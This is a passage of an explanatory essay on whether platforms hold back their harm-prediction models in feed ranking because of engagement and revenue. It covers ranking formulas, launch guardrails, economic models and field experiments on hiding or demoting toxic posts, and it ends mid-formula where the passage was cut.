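# Why platforms may not use their own AI models to improve moderation outcomes: the engagement trade-off

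## How platforms rank and moderate posts

Content moderation means deciding which posts, accounts and advertisements may stay on an online platform and how many people see them. Social media companies such as Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), YouTube and X do much of this with machine-learning models that estimate how likely an item is to be harmful, such as a scam or a post that encourages self-harm. The companies own these models and decide how far to act on their predictions. Critics have long argued that the companies act too little because they make money from attention, and some harmful posts attract a lot of it. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how the companies make money, rank posts and test changes before launch.

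### How attention becomes revenue

Most social media apps cost their users nothing, and advertisers pay instead. Advertising revenue over any period is a product of four quantities:

revenue = users × time per user × ads shown per unit of time × average price per ad

The first three together determine the number of ads shown, or impressions. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 12% higher. Together, these increases account for the 33% growth in advertising revenue (1.19 × 1.12 = 1.33) reported in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. Meta attributed the extra impressions to more users, more engagement and more frequent ads.

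"Engagement" here means what people do with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. It is distinct from retention, which is whether people keep coming back. Companies measure retention by counting daily active users or sessions (visits to the app).

Small changes in use are worth a lot of money to a company as large as Meta. Meta (2026) counted 3.60 billion people a day on its apps in June. In the third quarter, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). If ad frequency and prices stayed the same, a change that cut time spent by 0.1% would cost Meta about $63 million a quarter.

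Harmful material can also cost a platform money. The risks Meta lists for investors include advertisers cutting their spending because of "objectionable content" and users leaving because the company fails to limit it. The list also includes users feeling that the company's efforts to protect the platform have made their experience worse. Meta states that enforcement against ads that break its rules already lowers its revenue, and that the future effect "may be material". This loss does not depend on engagement, since a banned advertiser stops paying. Lawyers write risk lists to be exhaustive, so this one is evidence that the company sees pressures in both directions, but not of how large they are.

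### How a feed orders posts

When someone opens Instagram, the app has to pick a handful of posts out of a stock that nobody could scroll through. Engineers at Meta (2023) described how they do it for Explore, the tab where Instagram recommends new material. A cheap retrieval step pulls thousands of candidates from billions of items. A light model narrows these down, and a heavier, more accurate model scores the best 100. For each of them the heavy model estimates the probability that this particular viewer will click, like, press "see less" and so on. A formula then combines the separate probabilities into one number:

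value = a × (chance of a like) + b × (chance of a click) − c × (chance of a "see less") + further terms

The multipliers a, b and c are weights, and the whole formula is a value function. Posts with higher values appear higher in the feed. If a platform raises the weight on likes, posts that people like tend to rank higher.

X, formerly Twitter, uses the same design. The trade news site PPC Land reported from the company's published code that X's model predicts fifteen actions, from likes and replies to blocking and reporting. The weights are positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. They multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have already done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an explainer on the X code, uses this distinction to correct a claim, spread after the code came out, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are far rarer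 than likes, so they need a far larger weight to matter. In a hypothetical case, a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. If the weight on reports is 468 times the weight on likes, the report term cancels about 94% of the like term. If the chance of a report is only 0.001%, it cancels less than a tenth.

Real formulas are more complicated than a plain sum. Instagram (2020) described one that raises the probability of a like to one power and the probability that the viewer is *not* uninterested to another, then multiplies the two. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum, but the formula behaves differently from a plain sum at the extremes, because a post that the viewer will almost certainly reject scores close to zero however many other people might like it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey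 and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

Platforms set the weights separately from the prediction models. *SurvEval* (2026), a paper on re-ranking, describes them as "manually specified". At Meta, an optimisation program may search for good values, but engineers first choose which metric it should maximise and how far other metrics may fall. A limit on how far a metric may fall is called a guardrail. If a change reduces engagement or revenue by more than the guardrail allows, it does not go ahead.

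### One harm model, two feeds

Negative terms such as "see less" capture what a viewer dislikes. They do nothing about a harmful post that the viewer finds gripping. For that a platform needs a separate prediction of harm, and a weight to go with it:

score = sum of (weight × predicted engagement) − λ × predicted harm

λ (lambda) is the amount of predicted engagement the company will give up to avoid showing one post that is certain to be harmful.

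Suppose a platform can put one of two posts at the top of a feed. Post A has a predicted engagement of 10 and a harm probability of 0.6. Post B has a predicted engagement of 8 and a harm probability of 0.1.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | A |
| 4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | tie |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.4 | B |

The harm model is the same in every row, but it reverses the order of these two posts only when λ is above 4. That threshold is the gap in engagement (2) divided by the gap in harm probability (0.5).

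A more accurate harm classifier can change the ranking only if λ is high enough. If engineers improved the classifier until it gave A a harm probability of 0.95 and B one of 0.05, B would overtake A at a λ of about 2.2 instead of 4. A company with λ at 3 would then show B first without changing λ. A company with λ at 1 would still show A first, and at a λ of zero even a perfect classifier would not affect the ranking. When the more engaging post is also the less harmful one, it ranks first at any λ of zero or more. So the dispute is about posts like A, which are predicted to be both more engaging and more harmful.

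*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a 2025 paper, re-ranked posts from X with a classifier that scores how strongly each post expresses each of 19 human values. Users could set a weight between −1 and 1 on each value. A post that scores 6 for "caring" goes to the top for a user with a weight of 1 on that value and to the bottom for a user with a weight of −1. These simple weights miss preferences that depend on combinations of values, a limitation noted in the paper.

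No platform publishes a single λ, and most probably do not have one. Platforms use predictions of harm at several stages. Instagram removes posts that break its rules before it scores anything, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*. On Explore, Meta also drops objectionable items from a viewer's history before it looks for similar ones, and it can filter out or demote risky posts after the value function has run. λ stands for the combined effect of such rules on the final order. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms put substantial weight on measures of quality, a category in which they include scores for toxicity, nudity and spam, so this effect is not zero in practice. How large the weight is for a given harm, and what the company would give up to raise it, remain open questions.

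### Classifiers, removal and demotion

"Predicted harm" comes from a classifier. Typically, people label a large set of posts as breaking a rule or not, and a program learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a new post breaks the rule. The platform then has to decide how to treat posts with different probabilities, such as 0.3, 0.6 or 0.95.

The bluntest option is to remove every post that scores above a confidence threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts break a rule. With the threshold at 0.9, the platform might remove 20 posts, 19 of them correctly, which leaves one false positive (a harmless post removed) and 31 false negatives (harmful posts left up). With the threshold at 0.5, the same classifier might remove 60 posts, 40 of them correctly, which leaves 20 false positives and 10 false negatives. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the classifier is perfect,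 so the threshold a company picks implies how it weighs one against the other.

Demotion leaves a post up but ranks it lower, so fewer people see it. Because a wrongful demotion harms the author less than a wrongful removal, a company can demote on weaker evidence. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the strength of a demotion on Facebook can depend on how confident the system is and how often the author has broken the rules before. Borderline content comes close to breaking a rule without doing so. Meta makes it less visible "for those who prefer not to see it", which amounts to a different λ for each user.

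People decide which demotions a platform applies, and they change them over time. According to the public change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025), the company added demotions for bullying and incitement to violence in late 2021, and dropped its demotion of links to suspected cloaking domains in September 2022. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines, including those on ad farms, posts with suspicious patterns of virality, and unsafe reporting about suicide. Meta explained only one of these removals, which it attributed to a switch to personalised ranking, so the log doesn't show whether engagement played any part in the others. The log can also be out of date. In October 2024 Meta noted that it had not used its demotion of fake accounts since 2022 and had left this out of the log.

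Removal counts are a poor measure of how well moderation works. A platform can take down a million spam posts that nobody opened and leave up one scam that a million people watch. The moderation outcome, meaning what users are actually exposed to, is what matters for them. One measure of it is the share of all views that go to harmful posts.

### Four levels at which a company can pursue a goal

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement", and platforms often say that they "prioritise safety". Cunningham and colleagues point out that such statements can refer to any of four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective.

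| Level | What it decides | Time span | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals of the whole company or of a team | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdback objective | Whether a team has met its goals | 6–12 months | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch objective | Whether a new feature goes live | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
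| Value function objective | The order of posts in a feed | Each ranking | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A company can sincerely hold a topline goal and still undercut it when reviewing individual changes. Suppose one such goal is to reduce views of harmful posts, and an integrity team (the staff who work on reducing harm and abuse) proposes raising λ from 3 to 5. Where posts like A and B compete, B would rank first, so the top post's harm probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 and its predicted engagement from 10 to 8. If launch reviewers apply a guardrail on sessions or time spent and the proposal breaches it, λ stays at 3, even though the company still holds the goal and the classifier works as well as before.

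### Launch tests and holdouts

Launch reviews rely on randomised experiments. Engineers randomly assign users to the new or old ranking, wait a week or two, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change in ranking.

Two weeks is short, and some effects on use shrink, grow or reverse over the following months. Companies therefore also keep holdouts, which are random groups of users who stay on the old version long after everyone else has switched. A company can use a holdout to measure the combined effect of six months of launches, which is useful when each launch's effect was too small to judge alone. Facebook also kept one group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms than everyone else's, to see what effect those terms had.

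Both methods miss some effects. The long-running experiments that platforms described to Cunningham and colleagues, in which some users got a mostly chronological feed, measured effects only on viewers. If a ranking change leads authors to post less, or to post angrier things, a comparison between two groups of viewers will mostly miss it, because both groups see posts from the same pool. Some outcomes are also much easier to detect than others. Platforms record clicks and sessions for every user, and surveys can detect changes in specific experiences, such as seeing nudity or being bullied. Broad measures such as well-being typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being. Reviewers deciding whether to launch a safety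 change therefore get a precise figure for how much it reduces engagement, but often no usable figure for how it affects people's lives.

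## The incentive argument, premise by premise

A reviewer who sees the drawbacks of a safety change more clearly than its benefits may well reject it. That rejection alone doesn't show that the company has declined to use its AI, or that it did so for money. The incentive argument depends on both claims, so it helps to define declining without reference to motive and then ask what would make money the reason.

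### What counts as declining

A company declines to use a classifier if it knowingly acts on the classifier's predictions less than it could, when acting on them more would reduce people's exposure to harmful posts. The definition applies whether the company is protecting its revenue or is afraid of silencing a minority. It also covers classifiers that the company could readily build but chooses not to.

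| Form of declining | Example | Where evidence might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Never building it | Staff propose a fraud classifier and managers don't fund it | Planning documents, if anyone wrote them |
| Building it but not launching it | A demotion works in tests and goes no further | Experiment results with no matching launch |
| Launching a weakened version | Engineers test λ at 5 and launch it at 2 | The gap between tested and launched settings |
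| Setting a very high threshold | The platform acts only on posts that score above 0.99 | The share of harmful posts that score just below it |
| Using it only in emergencies | Stronger demotions run for an election week and then stop | The dates on which settings changed |
| Switching it off | The company drops a demotion it already uses | Change logs, or a rise in harmful views |

Outsiders will rarely learn of a classifier that a company never built, since there is no experiment to leak. A weakened launch is also easy to miss, because the company can truthfully announce that it launched something. In a similar case that didn't involve AI, Instagram tested hiding public "like" counts between 2019 and 2021, then made hiding them optional rather than the default, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*.

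A company is unable, rather than unwilling, to improve moderation if the best available classifier misses most harmful posts in some language, or flags so many harmless ones that stronger use would leave people worse off. One test is whether the company would use the classifier more if doing so had no effect on engagement or revenue. If it would not, because the errors would do too much harm, the problem is the technology. Executives often give this explanation. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) quotes Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that his company's tools had a higher error rate than he was happy with. He had some reason to say so, since in 2018 Facebook's hate-speech filter took down a post of the US Declaration of Independence.

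Declining to use AI to improve moderation is also different from using AI to save money on moderators. A company that replaces human reviewers with a classifier is using more AI, and the results may be better or worse. The same company can still refuse to let its classifiers affect ranking, so the amount of AI in its moderation is weak evidence of whether it is declining to use some of the AI it has.

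The definition is harder to apply when a company uses AI to remove record numbers of posts while its ranking still spreads borderline content. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that people engage more with posts as they get close to the line of what is allowed, even when they later say they dislike them. Such a company uses its AI to remove posts but has declined to use it to demote borderline ones, provided that it can identify them well enough and knows that demoting them would reduce exposure to harm. The definition therefore has to be applied to each classifier and each use of it, and a company cannot defend itself just by saying that it uses AI to moderate.

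The same commercial calculation can also produce both heavy removal and permissive ranking. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) analyses a platform funded by advertising. In an online appendix, the platform chooses both how much harmful content to offer and how much of it to remove publicly. Users don't notice the first choice but do notice removals, and the economists assume that people get some satisfaction from seeing a platform punish rule-breakers. Under some conditions, the platform does best by offering harmful posts and removing some of them, because the posts hold attention and the removals make the service more attractive. The cost of paying people to review posts limits how far the platform takes this strategy.

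### The five premises

The incentive argument can be set out as follows.

1. The company has, or could build, a model good enough to improve moderation outcomes.
2. Using the model lowers engagement.
3. Lower engagement lowers revenue, or another goal the company pursues, such as growth.
4. Managers decide by those measures.
5. Law, advertisers, reputation and conscience do not outweigh them.

Therefore the company will use the model less than users or society would want.

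All five premises have to hold for the same kind of harm. They could easily hold for hateful posts and fail for spam, so evidence about one harm doesn't apply to another without further argument.

Premise 1 would be false if tests at full strength failed to reduce exposure, or reduced it only by burying large numbers of harmless posts. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview about the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues, one speaker says companies understand some of the solutions and have good people working on them. This is evidence against a general claim that companies don't know what to do, but it doesn't show that the classifier for any given harm is good enough.

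A long holdout would refute premise 2 if people with the stronger demotion used the app as much as everyone else, or more. The type of content matters a lot here. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham separates low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, from posts he calls sensitive, such as nudity and hate speech. Low-quality posts attract clicks but put people off over time, so a platform that demotes them keeps more of its users. Sensitive posts tend to bring people back. If he is right, premise 2 is false in the long run for much low-quality material and true for much sensitive material.

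Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 holds. A platform that shows 0.3% fewer ads loses no revenue if advertisers will pay about 0.3% more for each ad in a cleaner feed. The lost visits might also be ones in which people saw few ads. So a fall in sessions doesn't necessarily reduce revenue, although a company may care about sessions for their own sake.

Premise 4 is about how companies make decisions, and internal records could refute it by showing that managers regularly launch safety changes even when they reduce engagement. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, companies with ad-funded platforms often tie staff targets, and the promotions or bonuses that go with them, to growth in engagement. Cunningham writes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but that leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally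 give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention. If so, a team can reject a change that its own leaders would have wanted. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that most platforms run no holdouts longer than a quarter, so the company may never find out. Better measurement might correct this mistake where the safety change would have been profitable, but where the change would really reduce revenue, it would only confirm the company's reason for rejecting it.

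Premise 5 would be false if fines, advertiser boycotts or the scruples of staff were strong enough to reverse a decision based on engagement. Concern for reputation can push either way. Cunningham observes that companies are criticized both for hosting sensitive content and for judging it, especially when it is political, so they prefer to target it through proxies. A company may also hold a model back out of a commitment to free expression. Engagement would then favor the same decision, so the decision alone can't show which motive mattered.

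A company can still moderate under the five premises. It will strengthen its use of a model until the next step costs more than the company gets back from loyal users, calmer advertisers and fewer legal problems. Where harmful posts attract little engagement, the company may use the model almost fully. According to Lawfare, some platforms go further and make sensationalist or misleading material ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement it attracts.

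The premises also don't fully establish the conclusion. They show only that the company uses the model less than it would if lost engagement cost it nothing. To conclude that it uses the model less than users would want, we must also assume that users would accept the lost engagement. They may not, perhaps because they visit less often when the feed has got worse for them, in which case the company is serving them by stopping early. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) explains why engagement is a poor guide to whether users are better off. It describes a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments on them and perhaps replying. More toxic posts would raise this person's engagement and make the person worse off.

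A moderation policy that is best for society must also account for people whom a harmful post affects even if they never open the app, and for benefits that go to rival platforms. In the field experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts spent more time on other sites, and no company has a commercial reason to count that as a gain.

Neither standard means "as much moderation as possible". *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) concludes that curbing toxic content can have psychological costs, estimated at about $158 per treated participant, possibly in part because it increases loneliness. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) describes a different problem, using an economic model in which a platform removes toxic posts without regard to politics. The remaining civil posts then reach more readers. For users in the political minority,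 most of these new readers are opponents, who may respond with hostility even to polite posts. If hostility between the camps is strong enough, minority users post less. This happens regardless of who controls moderation, so even an owner with no interest in profit would have some reason for restraint.

### An invented launch decision

Suppose an integrity team builds a model that demotes harmful posts and tests it for two weeks. Views of harmful posts fall by 20%, and sessions fall by 0.3%. The company's guardrail allows a loss of at most 0.1% of sessions, so the reviewers reject the model. The team raises the confidence threshold, softens the demotion and tries again. This version passes, and the company launches it.

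| | Full version | Weakened version |
|---|---|---|
| Change in harmful views | −20% | −8% |
| Change in sessions | −0.3% | −0.08% |
| Within the guardrail of 0.1%? | No | Yes |
| Harmful views left, out of 100 million a day | 80 million | 92 million |

The company can truthfully announce that its new AI has cut harmful views by 8%, but a critic with access to the test results can point out that the company gave up a further reduction of 12 million harmful views a day, 60% of the total reduction it had shown to be possible.

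The reviewers' choice makes some sense on its own terms. The weakened version loses 0.01% of sessions for each 1% cut in harmful views. The full version loses a further 0.22% of sessions to cut harmful views by another 12 percentage points, or about 0.018% per point. If revenue moved in step with sessions, a company with Meta's advertising revenue would lose about $189 million a quarter with the full version and $50 million with the weakened one.

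But a guardrail limits the loss of sessions regardless of the benefit, so the full version would have failed even if it had cut harmful views by 90%. A company that weighed harm against sessions, using a weight such as λ, would accept a larger loss of sessions for a larger reduction in harm. If a company applies a guardrail strictly instead, its reviewers may never have to decide how many lost sessions would be justified to prevent a harmful view.

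The rejection is fairly direct evidence for premise 4 but weaker evidence for the others. The test supports premise 2 only over two weeks, and use can recover after that. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. The table also doesn't show how many harmless posts the full version demoted. If there were many, the reviewers had a second reason to prefer the weaker version. Establishing that engagement decided the matter would require a record of the reviewers' discussion, or a comparable case in which a model with similar errors left sessions unchanged and was approved. The figures here are made up, but Facebook faced a similar choice over a model that predicted which posts users would call "bad for the world".

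### Moderation as a way to gain users

Economists have modelled versions of the incentive argument, and the results are less tidy than the five premises suggest. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang assume that extreme posts put readers off. Their users are spread evenly along a scale of extremeness from 0 to 1, and each posts at their own level, x. A user gains αx from posting, so more extreme users enjoy posting more. Each user also gains v from reading, but enjoys it less when posts are more extreme than their own. Milder posts do not reduce this enjoyment. People join if their overall benefit is positive. The platform removes every post above a cut-off, y, and users whose posts are removed leave. An ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it tries to maximize its number of users.

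With no moderation, mild users stay away. Lowering the cut-off loses extreme users and gains mild ones, which benefits the platform if people care enough about reading compared with posting (α below √(2v)). The platform lowers the cut-off until even the mildest user is just willing to join. At a cut-off of y, that user faces total unpleasantness of y²/2 and gains v from reading. The two are equal when the cut-off is √(2v).

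A planner who cared about users' total welfare would choose differently. The most extreme remaining user gains αy + v but bothers every milder user, which lowers their combined welfare by y². The planner would therefore stop removing people where y² = αy + v. In one illustration, Liu and colleagues use v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, which give the following cut-offs with a perfect classifier.

| Who decides | Most extreme content allowed | Share of potential users who join |
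|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded platform, no moderation | 1.00 | 47% |
| Ad-funded platform, best cut-off | 0.71 | 71% |
| Planner who maximises users' welfare | 0.61 | 61% |
| Subscription platform, best cut-off | 0.41 | 41% |

The ad-funded platform keeps users between 0.61 and 0.71, who harm others more than they benefit themselves, because each one is another person to show ads to. It therefore moderates less strictly than users' welfare requires, which is the incentive argument's conclusion. But premise 2 is false for most of the moderation in this example, because moving the cut-off from 1 to 0.71 increases the audience by half. For some values of α, the platform moderates when the planner would not. The subscription platform is stricter than the planner because it gives up some users to charge the rest more.

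Liu and colleagues then make the classifier imperfect. It removes offending posts with probability ½ + k and permitted ones with probability ½ − k, so accuracy rises with k and is perfect at k = ½. Once accuracy is high, improving it further leads both kinds of platform to relax their standards. Fewer mistakes keep mild users satisfied, which lets the platform keep more extreme users.

An ad-funded platform may prefer an imperfect classifier even if a perfect one is free. When the classifier misses some offending posts, a few extreme users have a reason to stay. As long as accuracy is fairly high, they outnumber the mild users who leave. If accuracy falls too far, the mild users who leave outnumber them, so profit peaks at some level below perfect accuracy. This holds only when users don't much mind having posts removed. If they mind a lot, extreme users leave anyway and the platform wants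 the best classifier it can get, as a subscription platform always does.

The result makes it harder to distinguish unwillingness from inability, because a company can truthfully say "our technology isn't good enough" when it has chosen not to improve it. The result doesn't show that any real company has made that choice, and the evidence for the theory is thin. Liu and colleagues compared the written policies of 103 platforms and found that those funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive ones. They call this consistent with their analysis but not conclusive, and a written policy is weak evidence of how good a company's classifiers are.

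### When harmful posts hold attention

Liu and colleagues assume that a user is worth the same to advertisers whether they stay for a minute or an hour. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski drop that assumption, which brings their theory much closer to the incentive argument. In their model, users choose how long to spend on the platform, and ads take up some of that time. Harmful content lowers a user's overall benefit from the platform but can make each additional minute harder to give up. The platform chooses what fraction of the feed is harmful.

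More harmful content then makes some people leave, but those who remain may spend longer on the app. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 50 minutes a day on an app, for a total of 50,000 minutes. With more harmful posts in the feed, 40 of them quit and the other 960 spend 54 minutes each, raising the total to 51,840. The platform can sell about 4% more advertising, even though its users are all worse off. If 100 people had quit instead, the total would have fallen to 48,600 minutes, leaving the platform with less advertising to sell. Premise 2 therefore depends on which effect is larger, which has to be measured in experiments because the theory doesn't determine it.

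Charging a subscription removes the incentive in the basic version, because people pay for the benefit they get and harmful content reduces that benefit. The incentive can return if the platform is more valuable when other people are active on it. Harmful posts make other users more active, so subscribers may be willing to pay more even though they dislike the posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that this can happen when the user base is large and not very sensitive to price.

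Advertisers also affect how much a platform moderates. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, study an ad-funded platform on which unsafe content puts advertisers' reputations at risk. The platform is likely to moderate less than is best for society when users and advertisers both favour such content, and more than is best when their preferences conflict. Premise 5 can therefore fail to the point of reversing the argument's conclusion.

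*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether competition helps users depends on how many of them consider the harm when they choose a platform. If most do, a monopoly shows little harmful content, because it would otherwise lose them. Once a rival appears, the dominant platform has to show even less to keep these careful users. If they are most of the market, it does so and everyone benefits. If they are a moderate share and the dominant platform has a strong enough advantage, it lets most of them go and fills the feed with harmful content for the users who remain. In that range, people would have been better off under the monopoly.

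## What reducing harmful posts does to engagement and revenue

Platforms have measured for years, mostly in private, how changes to the feed affect people's use of it. Academics can now measure this without the platforms' cooperation by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension that edits the feed before it appears on screen. These experiments test premise 2, that using a harm model lowers engagement. A few also bear on premise 3, that lower engagement lowers revenue.

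### The correlation between engagement and harm

Zuckerberg said in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules. This is a correlation, and Facebook's researchers found similar ones. An internal analysis from 2020, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, found that users surveyed by Facebook rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad for the world" more often and "good for the world" less often than average. Another internal analysis, from 2019, found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system. Outside researchers who studied Facebook and Twitter posts in 2021 found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

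Correlations of this kind can mislead, because researchers usually see only the posts that ranked high enough to be shown. Suppose a platform with a λ of 5 shows only posts that score at least 8. A harmless post needs a predicted engagement of 8 to be shown, while a post with a harm probability of 0.6 needs 11. Among the posts people see, the harmful ones will then tend to be more engaging, even if harm and engagement are unrelated across all posts. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, but many of the platform staff at their workshop still thought they had enough evidence of a real negative relationship between quality and engagement, and said it was large.

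Harmful posts don't always get more engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Ending engagement-based ranking also doesn't necessarily reduce harmful content. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

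Testing premise 2 takes an experiment, because even a perfectly measured correlation wouldn't settle it. When a platform hides a post, the user moves on to the next one, so the loss depends on how much more engaging the harmful post was than its replacement and on whether the user comes back the next day.

### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran the most direct test, a field experiment with 742 people, recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed an extension on their desktop browsers. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen treatment group without notifying them. An open-source classifier estimated the fraction of human raters who would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive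 people out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3.

The intervention removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. The number of ads people saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. An index of nine engagement measures across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. The latest version of the paper, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026, reports the same pattern of less time, less content and fewer ads.

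A 9.2% loss of time is enormous for a company that might reject a change because it reduced sessions by 0.1%. But the intervention was much stronger than most platforms would consider. At a threshold of 0.3, the extension hid posts that seven out of ten raters would not have called toxic. A company that acted only above 0.9 would hide far fewer posts and presumably lose far less time, though the experiment didn't test a second threshold. The experiment also covered only desktop browsers, where participants said they spent 56% of their Facebook time. If their phone use stayed the same, their total Facebook time fell by about 5%.

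In an earlier Facebook experiment, researchers reduced the number of posts people saw from like-minded sources and found no effect on time spent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite this in reply to the objection that any interference with a carefully tuned feed might reduce use, whatever it removes. They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that didn't involve anyone's feed. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments (an 18% increase), although they knew that this would earn them nothing extra. So toxicity seems to attract attention by itself, at least for the time it takes to read a few comments.

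The posts and comments the treatment group wrote were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a whole platform hid toxic posts, its users would see less toxicity both because the platform hid some of it and because people wrote less of it. An experiment on a few hundred people captures only the reduction in exposure from hiding posts, because almost everyone whose posts they read is outside the experiment. It may therefore understate both the benefit of such a policy and the loss of engagement.

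Curiosity may not be the only reason people used the platforms less. In their later trial on mental health, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts for some of 664 people, again for six weeks. Hiding these posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and increased loneliness by 0.34. In a third group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random, and this had no effect on mental health. The harm from hiding toxic posts was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics rather than friends. Readers also learn from a friend's toxic post what people they know are arguing about. People may therefore have spent less time on the platforms partly because they found the filtered feed less useful. In that case, filtering would reduce engagement and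 also take something useful away from users.

### A random feed in India

For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), Kalra worked with an Indian video app similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users. She calls it TipTop to keep its identity secret. For one month, 2 million users got posts chosen at random while 6 million stayed on the normal personalised feed. Kalra counted a post as toxic if the app classed it as political and a Google classifier scored it as abusive, a method meant to capture attacks on India's Muslim minority.

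Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the app and viewed 14% fewer posts of any kind. Engagement fell much more than in the browser experiment, and the intervention was much less precise. A user with the normal feed viewed 247 posts in the month, of which 19 (7.7%) were toxic. By Kalra's percentages, a user with a random feed viewed about 212, of which 14 (6.5%) were toxic. The toxic share fell only a little, and roughly half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing fewer posts altogether.

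The experiment therefore measures how much the app gains from personalisation, but provides little evidence of how much it would lose by using a harm classifier. A classifier could have removed those five toxic posts a month and left the other 242 as they were. With the random feed, people who had seen the fewest toxic posts before the experiment even saw more of them, 13 in the month instead of 10.

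In Kalra's experiment, people who had viewed the most toxic posts beforehand saw 49% fewer of them and cut their total viewing by 23%, the largest drop of any group. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, these people also reported spending more time on other platforms. Treated users as a whole viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely to share the ones they saw. Kalra concludes that they were seeking out material they already liked. If so, a platform that reduces toxic posts when its rivals do not loses some of its keenest users to those rivals, and part of the harm moves there with them.

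### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi and colleagues tested demoting posts instead of hiding them, in a ten-day experiment on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The first three days were a baseline. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for partisan violence or distrust of other people. For one treatment group, the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. A second treatment group saw more such posts than usual.

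In the first of these groups, exposure to hostile posts was 91% lower than in its control group. Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and they reported less anger and sadness while scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in sessions, time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small.

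"Small" needs a scale, though. Participants with the cleaner feed averaged 1.49 sessions a day, against 1.53 in the control group. This 2.6% difference is well within the range of chance, but it is also 26 times the guardrail of 0.1% in the invented launch decision. An experiment with a few hundred people per group can't distinguish a loss that a platform would find intolerable from no loss at all. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if each group contains about

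16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people

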